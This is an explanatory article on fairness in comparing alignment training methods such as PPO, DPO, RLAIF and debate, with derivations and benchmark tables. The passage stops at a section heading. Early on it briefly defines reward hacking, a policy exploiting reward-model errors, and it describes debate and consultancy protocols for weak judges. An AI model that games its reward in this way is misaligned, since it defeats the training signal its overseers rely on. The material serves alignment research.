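# Information parity in comparisons of alignment training methods

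## How alignment methods are trained and compared

In alignment training, developers adjust a language model that can already predict text so that its answers fit what people want from it. Papers often report that one alignment method beats another. These rankings depend on the methods, but also on how many labels each method had, who provided them, which prompts were used and how much tuning was done. A comparison of two methods has information parity when both are allowed to use the same sources of evidence about the desired behaviour.

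Two papers reached different conclusions about Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on comparisons between answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO and ranked it first. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to a human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) put PPO ahead on dialogue and programming. For dialogue, both papers used the same public data, some 170,000 human comparisons of assistant replies released by the AI company Anthropic.

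The 2023 and 2024 comparisons used different PPO setups, though. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) trained DPO themselves but took a ready-made PPO model from a public source. They could not get it to beat an untuned base model, so as a substitute for PPO they drew 128 answers from a fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest predicted score. On the Reddit summaries, PPO instead had the advantage, because it used extra unlabelled posts that DPO did not. Xu and colleagues (2024) tuned PPO carefully, using large batches and two other adjustments. Their PPO model generated new answers throughout training and learned from the scores, while plain DPO learned from a fixed set of pairs. On the programming tasks, PPO's reward came from running the code against test cases.

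So the two headlines do not settle which algorithm is better. Working out what each side had requires some knowledge of the machinery.

### From example answers to a reward model

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. SFT minimizes

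$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

so the examples become more probable. The literature calls the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

Good example answers are expensive to produce, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there may be no single right answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The next step is therefore to collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one.

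RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, turns those labels into a reward model, a model that can give any answer a score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r(x,y)$ the score, then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

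Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a lead of one point means that the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model $r_\phi$ means making the observed labels as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt would not change its result. DPO later uses this property.

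*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports how much data each training stage used. SFT used about 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations. The reward model was trained on another dataset of 33,000 prompts, for which labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time. Four ranked answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so there were far more comparisons than prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

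### PPO and DPO

With a reward model in hand, the developers could simply push the policy towards high scores. But the reward model is only reliable near the kind of answers on which it trained, and a policy under enough pressure will find its errors. Raising the reward by exploiting such errors, without doing the task better, is reward hacking. To limit it, RLHF adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

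$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right).$$

The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answer distribution has moved from the reference model's. It equals the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. The larger $\beta$ is, the more the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model to gain reward.

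Early large-scale RLHF systems mostly used PPO for this maximization. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It also works for text, where the action is choosing the next token. In each round, the policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty. Another network, the value model, predicts how much reward to expect at each point in the text. The advantage $\hat A_t$ of token $t$ is the reward the answer received minus the value model's prediction at that point. The update makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and the new policy then writes fresh answers for the next round.

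What distinguishes PPO from simpler algorithms of this family is a brake on each update. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right],$$

with $\epsilon$ around 0.2. Once a good token has become 20% more likely, the objective offers no further gain for pushing it up in that round.

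Training with PPO therefore involves a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value model, and it requires generating text during training, which is slow. Some versions add more. For example, training for the main InstructGPT models also mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning updates, because PPO alone had reduced performance on several public benchmarks.

DPO does away with the separate reward model and the sampling loop. It starts from the observation that the KL-regularized objective has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, works through the algebra: maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution, and that divergence reaches zero only when the two are equal. The best policy for a reward $r$, and the same equation solved for $r$, are therefore

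$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a normalizing sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting the right-hand expression into the reward-model loss, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

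$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right], \quad\text{where}\quad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This is an ordinary classification loss on preference pairs. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO still fits a reward, $s_\theta$, but does so implicitly, through the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. In theory, PPO and DPO therefore pursue the same objective from the same labels, which makes comparisons between them look cleaner than they often are.

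### Where the answers and the labels come from

PPO trains online, on answers sampled from the current policy. Standard DPO trains offline, on a fixed set of answers produced beforehand by a person or a model, possibly one quite different from the model being trained. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) separates four factors that a comparison can vary: the preference data, the learning algorithm, the reward model, and the unlabelled prompts from which the policy generates answers. Even when the study's experiments gave both algorithms the same labelled data, PPO also had the answers it generated during training.

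DPO, like PPO, can be trained online. In the iterative DPO that Xu and colleagues ran on dialogue, the current model writes new answers, a learned reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The updated model then becomes the reference model for the next round. Standard DPO uses neither newly sampled answers nor a reward model, so a result reported "for DPO" may depend on either of two different sets of inputs.

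In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model supplies the labels or rewards instead of people. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, prompted a large general-purpose model with instructions, a text and two candidate answers, and recorded the probabilities it gave to the tokens "1" and "2" as its choice. These probabilities form a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4, which carries more information than the choice of a winner alone. Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the team prompted the model twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, and averaged the results. In some set-ups the model also wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The team then trained a reward model on these labels and applied reinforcement learning as in RLHF, using REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO.

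Lee and colleagues also tried direct RLAIF, which has no separately trained reward model. Instead, the labelling model rates each new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy trains. The reward is the average rating weighted by the probability the model assigns to each score, $\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y)$, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. One advantage is that this avoids relying on a reward model trained on the initial policy's answers, which becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them. Both forms of RLAIF add information from the labelling model and from the instructions in its prompt. In the main experiments, the labelling model was much larger than the policy.

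### Labels from a weak judge

Every method described so far assumes that someone can tell a better answer from a worse one. This assumption starts to fail if the policy knows more than the people or models supervising it. Debate and consultancy are meant to help a judge, the person or weaker model that decides which answer is correct.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two agents against each other. The agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's errors. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. This has to be tested with real judges and real questions, and the kind of judge can matter, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models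 Do Not* (2026) illustrates.

The protocols have since taken a fairly standard form. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, gave a judge questions with two candidate answers, one of them correct, and varied the help it got:

- In direct question answering the judge chooses alone. On reading-comprehension questions there are two versions, one in which the judge sees the source article and one in which it does not.
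- In consultancy a single speaker argues for an answer that the experimenters assign, and the judge may put questions to it. Kenton and colleagues ran every question twice, once with the consultant on each side, so it argued for the wrong answer exactly half the time.
- In open consultancy the speaker chooses which answer to argue for.
- In debate two speakers argue for opposite answers, over three rounds by default, and the judge then reads the transcript.
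- In open debate one of the two speakers chooses its answer and the other must take the opposite side.

On the reading-comprehension questions, the speakers could see the article but the judge could not. The judge had a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. The judge saw the speakers' arguments but not their private reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues meant the assigned consultant, which is wrong half the time by design, as a worst case of RLHF in which the feedback cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Open consultancy is closer to how a model would behave in ordinary use.

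A judge's verdict can be used as a training signal in two ways. It has the same form as a preference label, so it could be used to train a reward model or in DPO. It could also be used to reward the speakers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges reported probabilities instead of only choosing an answer. If such a judge gives answer A a probability $p$, the speaker for A could receive a reward of $p$ and its opponent $1-p$. A consultant's reward could likewise be the judge's confidence in its answer, but no opponent would be rewarded for contradicting it. Kenton and colleagues prompted existing models to play the roles, without either kind of training, and used the judge's accuracy as a proxy for how good the training signal would be.

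### Yardsticks and inputs

That accuracy is easy to define because the questions have known answers. Open-ended tasks don't, so researchers score training methods on them in different ways. A common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a person or a strong model picks one method's answer over another's or over a fixed reference answer. When the true reward is known, as in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment on generating positive film reviews, researchers can plot reward against KL divergence and see which method gets more reward at the same divergence. Ivison and colleagues instead averaged scores over 11 benchmarks, from mathematics to safety.

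The table lists each method's inputs. The trained methods normally start from an SFT model. For the judge protocols, the output label is the verdict.

| Method | Labels | Prompts | Newly sampled text | Reward model | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Example answers | Prompts with examples | None | None | None |
| RLHF with PPO | Preference pairs | Labelled prompts for the reward model; prompts without labels for the policy | Answers from the current policy | Trained on the pairs | None |
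| DPO | Preference pairs | Prompts in the pairs | None | Implicit in the policy | None |
| Iterative DPO | Preference pairs, then machine labels on new answers | Labelled prompts, then prompts without human labels | Answers from the latest policy, each round | Separate model, or automatic tests | None |
| RLAIF | Preferences from a labelling model | As for RLHF | Answers from the current policy | Trained on the AI labels | None |
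| Direct RLAIF | Ratings from a labelling model | Prompts without labels | Answers from the current policy | The labelling model itself | None |
| Direct question answering | Verdict of the judge | Question and two answers, sometimes a source text | None | None | None |
| Consultancy, assigned or open | Verdict of the judge | Question and two answers; the speaker may also have a source text | Arguments and replies | None | One |
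| Debate, assigned or open | Verdict of the judge | Question and two answers; the speakers may also have a source text | Arguments from both sides | None | Two |

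## What it means for two methods to receive the same information

PPO and DPO can train on the same preference pairs and still differ in prompts, sampled answers and reward model. Whether a comparison between them is fair depends on which of these differences count as information.

Two methods have information parity when they may use the same sources of evidence about the desired behaviour. A source is anything from which an ideal reasoner, with unlimited time to think, could learn what the behaviour should be. Examples include a file of labels, a labeller who will answer 500 more questions, an article that contains the answer, and the weights of a model trained on a lot of human writing. Any limit on a source's use is part of the source, so a labeller who will answer 5,000 questions is a different source from one who will answer 500.

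Under this definition, parity depends on which sources each method may use, whether or not it uses them. If both methods may use a set of written critiques and one ignores them, parity still holds, and the waste is attributed to that method. Anything a method computes for itself from shared sources does not count as an additional source.

Compute parity is a separate condition, in which the methods use the same amount of computation, measured in a stated unit. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources for systems of several models: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, delay, independent samples and calls to outside tools. Two designs can rarely match on all six, so the experimenter has to declare which ones to match before looking at the results.

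Tuning parity means putting the same effort into choosing each method's hyperparameters and prompts. A study can have information parity without tuning parity. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), online and offline training relied on the same preference dataset, but the team pooled many hyperparameter settings for offline training and used a single fixed setting for online training. Online training still performed better, so the imbalance does not threaten the result.

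Equal cost is also different from equal information, because the same money can buy very different inputs. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) prices a human preference pair at \$1.30 and a synthetic pair, written and labelled by models, at about one cent. At those prices, \$1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

### The inputs that can differ

- The number of labels. Counting takes some care, since the pairs that come from a single ranking are not worth as many separate judgements.
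- Their detail. A label can be a bare choice, a probability, a score for each aspect of the answer or a written correction, and counting bits is one way to put these on a common scale.
- Who gives them. Two of the human datasets that Banerjee and colleagues tested gave opposite results. HelpSteer3, in which annotators followed written guidelines, kept improving the models as the budget grew. SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, left every model family below its untrained baseline.
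- Unlabelled prompts, from which a policy can generate further answers during training.
- Access to a reward model. The model may have learned from labels that the other method never had.
- Material shown to the judge. In a reading-comprehension debate, a judge who has the article can check a claim against it, and a judge without it depends on the speakers.
- The starting model. Two policies that begin from different checkpoints differ in everything those checkpoints had already learned.

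### Why a reward model fitted to shared labels adds nothing

PPO's separate reward model is not an extra source of information if the developers fitted it only to the shared labels, although it may look like one. This follows from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory.

The mutual information $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$ measures how much knowing $Y$ reduces the uncertainty $H$ about $X$. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, someone who already knows $Y$ learns nothing more about $X$ from $Z$. The three variables then form a Markov chain, written $X \to Y \to Z$, and satisfy the data processing inequality $I(X;Y) \ge I(X;Z)$.

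Now let $T$ be the labellers' preferences, $D$ their labels, $R$ the reward model and $\pi$ the policy. Training computes $R$ from the labels and some random numbers, then computes $\pi$ from $R$ and more random numbers. This gives

$$T \to D \to R \to \pi, \qquad I(T;D)\;\ge\; I(T;R)\;\ge\; I(T;\pi).$$

The proof, which Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives in general form, takes one line for the first step:

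$$I(T;D) = I(T;(D,R)) = H(T)-H(T\mid D,R)\;\ge\; H(T)-H(T\mid R) = I(T;R).$$

The first equality holds because $R$ adds no information about $T$ once $D$ is known. The inequality holds because discarding $D$ cannot reduce the uncertainty about $T$. The same argument applies to the policy, one step further along the chain.

A summary can contain as much information about a question as the data it came from. If a coin has one of two known biases, the number of heads in 100 tosses contains as much information about the bias as the full list of tosses. At best, a reward model does the same for a set of labels, compressing them without loss.

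Answers sampled from the policy don't add evidence. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that sampling cannot create new human preferences, because a reward model trained on the existing preferences labels the new answers.

However, a reward model also depends on the pretrained weights $W$ from which it started, and these already reflect a good deal about what people like. The chain therefore holds only given shared weights, and the exact statement is $I(T;R\mid W) \le I(T;D\mid W)$. If the reward model starts from weights that the other method cannot use, this inequality no longer guarantees that the reward model adds no information.

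A reward model can still be useful, because the inequality describes what an ideal reasoner could extract, and real training runs fall well short of that. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a Sudoku, where filling in more squares makes the puzzle easier even if the given numbers already fix the solution. They also prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same solution from the same labels, but only under idealized conditions.

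Some researchers have proposed measures of information that account for limits on computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define one that computation can increase, violating the data processing inequality. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play from the rules of its games without human data. By the classical measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, so that measure is not useful for describing what happened.

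The classical measure of information is still the right one for comparing methods. If parity were judged by usable information, a method that made better use of the same data would count as having received more information, and none of its advantage could be credited to the method itself.

### Five hard cases

A reward model trained on outside data can give PPO information that DPO lacks. Ivison and colleagues trained one 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset, and another on a mixture of six datasets. PPO with the second model does not have parity with DPO trained on UltraFeedback alone. Training DPO on the mixture too would restore parity. Only by running the experiment did they learn that the extra data did not improve PPO's results. The reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of whether it prefers the better answer, rose from 61.0 to 79.8,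 but the trained policy's average over the benchmarks fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

Using a larger reward model also breaks parity, though less obviously, since the labels stay the same. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, also fitted to UltraFeedback, the policy's accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8k rose from 53% to 58% and its overall average from 62.2 to 62.8. Even if both reward models were pretrained on the same text, the larger one may have retained more of it, and the DPO side had no access to those weights. DPO on the same data averaged 61.0, so PPO led by 1.8 points with the larger reward model and by 1.2 with one the same size as the policy, and only the 1.2-point lead bears on the algorithms. The effect of reward model size varies by task. On summarization, Swamy and colleagues found little or no relation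 between a reward model's size and how well it picked the best of several answers.

Fresh human labels on the policy's own answers are new evidence. The answers come from computation, but the labels record opinions that no earlier label captured. Two methods therefore lack parity if only one gets such labels, but have it if the same labellers can answer the same number of questions for each. This holds even if the labellers answer all the questions before training for one method and during training for the other, and choosing the questions then counts as part of the method.

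Extra prompts without labels are a borderline case. They add nothing about which of two answers people prefer, but they do show what people ask. Because the desired behaviour includes answering those questions well, the stricter choice is to count them as information. In practice, their effect depends on how closely they resemble the test. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the prompts available to online DPO on a summarization task and saw almost no improvement. Ivison and colleagues' best PPO model trained with prompts from GSM8k's training set scored 62% on the GSM8k test, up from 46% before preference training. A broader mixture of mathematics and coding prompts did not raise the overall average.

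The last case is a second debater with the same weights as the first. Both copies have the same question and, if there is one, the same article, so the second adds arguments and computation but no new data. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves more generally that if the speakers hold no private evidence about the answer beyond their shared context, no transcript adds information to that context. Tran and Kiela (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. A single model with the full context could write all the messages itself and then apply the same final rule, so its lowest achievable error is no higher than the multi-agent system's.

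A debate can have information parity with a single speaker, but it won't have compute parity unless someone arranges it. By the token count in *PACE*, two debaters who speak for three rounds and read each other's previous message use as many tokens as $6 + 4r$ separate answers, where $r$ is the answer's share of the prompt and answer together. That is eight answers if the prompt and answer are equally long. This difference in compute can change which method ranks higher. In one set of 14 pairings of model and benchmark that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed, five debating agents averaged 71.5% and a single answer averaged 67.0%, but a majority vote over five answers reached 74.7%.

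*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a model of when several agents help, notes that the theorems favouring a single agent assume that its accuracy does not fall as its context fills up. Tran and Kiela also allow for this. The theorems also concern a reader who has the shared context, whereas a judge who cannot see the article knows it only through the speakers. A transcript with two speakers and a transcript with one are both noisy products of the same article, and neither is computed from the other, so the data processing inequality does not rank them. Debate could therefore leave such a judge better informed than consultancy, even if both draw on the same sources.

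### When an advantage belongs to the method

The case for requiring parity is an argument with three premises.

1. To credit an advantage to a method is to claim that the method would still win if nothing else differed.
2. An experiment measures a package: a method together with its inputs, its computation and its tuning.
3. Inputs can change the result while the method stays the same.

It follows that a gap measured with unequal inputs does not, on its own, show that the method is better. In symbols, let $f(A,s)$ be the result of method A with inputs $s$. Then

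$$f(A,s_1)-f(B,s_2)=\underbrace{\big[f(A,s_1)-f(B,s_1)\big]}_{\text{method}}+\underbrace{\big[f(B,s_1)-f(B,s_2)\big]}_{\text{inputs}}.$$

If nobody has run B with inputs $s_1$, neither bracket is known. The first bracket also gives A's lead only with $s_1$, and that lead could be larger, smaller or negative with other inputs.

The third premise is empirical, and the evidence for it is strong. Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 preference datasets. Average scores ranged from 56.2 to 61.0, excluding the two Chatbot Arena datasets, which badly damaged the safety scores. Switching from DPO to PPO on the same data raised the average score by 0.7 points. A careless choice of data could therefore shift scores by several times that amount and hide the difference between the algorithms.

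*PACE* counts a gain in comparisons of computation only if the baseline used at least as much of the matched resources. Applied to information, this rule would let a method get credit without parity if it beat a baseline that had more information. However, the baseline may have lost because the extra data harmed it. When Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 230 human-labelled summary pairs, its win rate fell from 41% to 20%, and it took about 6,000 pairs to recover.

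Information parity is also not enough by itself. With the evidence equalized, the gap could still come from computation or tuning.

### Fixed inputs and fixed cost

A defender of RLAIF could object that cutting the AI labels down to the number of human ones removes the reason for using the method. Developers use AI labels because they can afford so many, not because they expect each one to be better than a human label. Supporters of PPO could make a similar objection because it can learn from unlabelled prompts, and so could supporters of debate, which exists to give the judge a second speaker.

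The complaint is fair if the aim is to choose what to build. It doesn't help if the aim is to find out why one system did better. These are two questions, and a paper can answer either. The fixed-input question asks whether $f(A,s) > f(B,s)$ for the same inputs $s$. The fixed-cost question lets each method buy the inputs that suit it best within a budget $C$:

$$\max_{s:\,c_A(s)\le C} f(A,s)\quad\text{against}\quad \max_{s:\,c_B(s)\le C} f(B,s),$$

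where $c_A(s)$ is the price of the inputs plus the price of running A on them. Only the fixed-input question requires information parity.

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose each preference pair costs \$1. Method A samples new answers during training, which costs another \$1 per pair, and method B does not. With $n$ pairs, let A's win rate be $54 + 6\log_2(n/1000)$ percent and B's be $50 + 6\log_2(n/1000)$ percent. A is always four points better than B with the same pairs.

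| Question (invented figures) | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inputs: 4,000 pairs each | 66% | 62% | A |
| Fixed cost: \$8,000 each | 4,000 pairs, 66% | 8,000 pairs, 68% | B |

B wins the budget comparison because the money A spends on sampling lets B double its data, which is worth six points. A would win both comparisons if sampling cost less than about 59 cents per pair. It would also win both, narrowly, if labels cost \$2 and sampling still cost \$1, because expensive labels favour the method that gains more from each label.

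Real rankings reverse in the same way. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of choosing among a model's solutions to mathematics problems. One takes the most common answer, and the other has a model write out 32 checks of each solution and picks the solution with the best score. With the same number of solutions, checking wins. But each check could be twice as long as a solution, so by the paper's formula one checked solution takes as much computation as 65 unchecked ones. When both methods were given the same small amount of computation, taking the most common answer worked better. Checking needed eight times as much computation to match it, and 128 times as much to gain 3.8%.

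Preference data for training shows a similar reversal. On helpfulness, Banerjee and colleagues found that synthetic pairs matched or beat human pairs at every budget tried with both, from \$100 to \$1,000. But for two of the three models, 10,000 human pairs, which cost \$13,000, beat the best result from any number of synthetic pairs. For those two models, human data was better per pair, although synthetic data was better per dollar. Using equal numbers of pairs did not give full information parity, because the prompts and answers differed as well as the labels.

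Comparisons at a fixed cost also go out of date. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) counts its main budgets in training examples partly because the price of model-written data changes so often. In February 2025, the paper's demonstrations written by GPT-4o cost \$0.0023 each, and its preference labels cost \$0.0011, about half as much. A different price ratio could change which mixture of the two gives better results for the same money, even though each training run would give the same result as before.

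## RLHF and DPO trained on the same preference labels

PPO-based RLHF and DPO are among the easiest methods to compare on equal inputs, because both can learn from the same preference pairs. In the most careful test, PPO performed slightly better. That advantage is hard to find on newer models, and several of the better-known gaps between the two methods come from comparisons that used different data, a larger reward model or a badly tuned version of one method.

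### What the original paper compared

In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues compared it with PPO on dialogue, Reddit summaries and film reviews, but PPO had different inputs in each task. For dialogue, they had only a ready-made PPO model and best-of-128 sampling as a substitute for PPO, so that result is weak evidence about PPO.

On the Reddit summaries, both methods trained the same SFT model on the same human preferences. DPO led by about four points, even though PPO also had the extra posts. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's 26% of the time. When human volunteers compared the two methods' Reddit summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time with a prompt that asked only which summary covered the important points better,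 and 54% of the time with a prompt that also asked for no irrelevant detail. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because it came closer to the human choices.

The film review experiment was cleaner. The model had to continue a review from its opening words and make it positive, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them with the classifier, which gave six pairs per opening. DPO trained on these pairs. One version of PPO used a reward model fitted to the same pairs, and another used the classifier's scores directly. DPO earned more reward than either version at every KL divergence.

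The second version of PPO had the true reward and DPO did not, so a lack of information cannot explain this result. The objective cannot explain it either. The exact solution of the KL-regularized objective has the highest reward possible at its KL divergence, so if DPO's policy did better, PPO must have failed to find the best policy for its own objective. The experiment is good evidence that PPO was hard to run well in 2023, but it does not show how a well-run PPO would compare with DPO.

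### The same pairs on five datasets

Ivison and colleagues came closest to answering that question. Every run started from Tülu 2 13B, a supervised fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, as did PPO's reward model. For each of five datasets, DPO trained directly on the preference pairs, while PPO fitted its reward model to the same pairs and used their prompts. To save computation, the team cut the three largest datasets to 60,908 pairs each, the size of UltraFeedback. The scores below are averages over the benchmark suite, on which the starting model scored 56.8.

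| Dataset | Pairs in full set | DPO, full set | DPO, capped | PPO, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 57.8 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 59.2 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

When trained on the same preference pairs, PPO outscored DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. The difference was narrowly significant in a paired t-test (p < 0.05), but that test does not measure how much scores vary between repeats of the same run. An appendix on training speed hints at this variation, as PPO with the same UltraFeedback set-up averaged 61.7 there instead of 62.2. If repeats commonly differ by half a point, PPO's leads on HH-RLHF and Nectar are weak evidence on their own. Still, if the two methods were equally good, the same one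 would lead on all five datasets by chance only one time in 16.

According to a footnote in the paper, PPO also used answers generated during training. These answers preserve information parity, because the reward model that scored them came from the shared pairs and shared weights, but they break compute parity. On UltraFeedback, PPO took three days plus about ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. Tuning was closer to equal. The team searched over settings for both methods in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, although PPO had more settings.

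The table also shows that the cap lowered DPO's scores. On each of the three datasets that the team cut, DPO with all the pairs scored higher than PPO with 60,908. On StackExchange, for example, the full set raised DPO's score from 56.7 to 57.8, past PPO's 57.3. A difference in the number of labels could therefore easily have reversed the ranking. Nobody ran PPO on the full sets, so these results don't show that DPO is better than PPO when both have more data.

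PPO's lead was also uneven across skills:

- In coding it led by 2.9 points on average, and it was ahead on every dataset.
- In safety it led by 2.3 points, but nearly all of this came from Chatbot Arena, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. On the other four datasets DPO was ahead by an average of 0.2.
- In reasoning it led by 1.3 points, mostly because of a 5.4-point lead on Nectar.
- In truthfulness it trailed by 2.5 points, although it was ahead on UltraFeedback.

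Factuality and instruction following barely differed. Of these leads, only the one in coding looks like a general property of PPO in this experiment.

### The algorithm's share and the reward model's share

The best model in the study was trained using PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model. It led DPO by 1.8 points, of which 1.2 came from the algorithm and 0.6 from the larger reward model. These shares are rough. The appendix lists the score for PPO with the smaller reward model as 61.7 instead of 62.2, which would change the shares to 0.7 and 1.1 points. The team also lowered the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 for the larger reward model, although lowering it with the smaller one had made results worse.

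Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B with the same hyperparameters. PPO again scored higher than DPO, although one sentence in the paper reverses their order.

| Training on UltraFeedback | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.0 | 64.1 |
| PPO, reward model the size of the policy | 62.2 | 64.9 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 62.8 | 65.8 |

On Llama 3, the algorithm accounts for 0.8 points of PPO's 1.7-point lead, and the larger reward model accounts for the other 0.9. A paper that reported only the first and last rows would have made the algorithm's effect look about twice as large as it was.

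The choice of dataset mattered more than either. With Chatbot Arena 2024 included, DPO's averages went as low as 51.5. But a range over 14 datasets will naturally exceed a gap between two algorithms, so it is fairer to use the average difference between two datasets picked at random. That difference is 2.5 points, more than three times PPO's average lead. The datasets differed in size as well as quality, but size was a poor guide to the results. HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs gave 58.0, and all 158,530 pairs of HH-RLHF gave 58.1.

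The method of turning ratings into preference pairs affected results as much as the choice of algorithm did. UltraFeedback gives each answer an overall score and separate scores for aspects such as helpfulness. DPO averaged 60.3 when the overall score determined the preferred answer and 61.0 when the mean of the aspect scores did.

Extra unlabelled prompts did not add to PPO's lead. When the team replaced part of the UltraFeedback prompts with mathematics and coding prompts, the overall average fell by between 0.3 and 0.7 points with all four reward models they tried. On Llama 3, the same change lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9. The gain on GSM8k, to 62%, depended on two inputs that DPO did not have: prompts from that test's own training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. With the smaller UltraFeedback reward model, prompts from outside UltraFeedback gave worse mathematics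 scores than UltraFeedback's own.

### Larger leads on dialogue, safety and code

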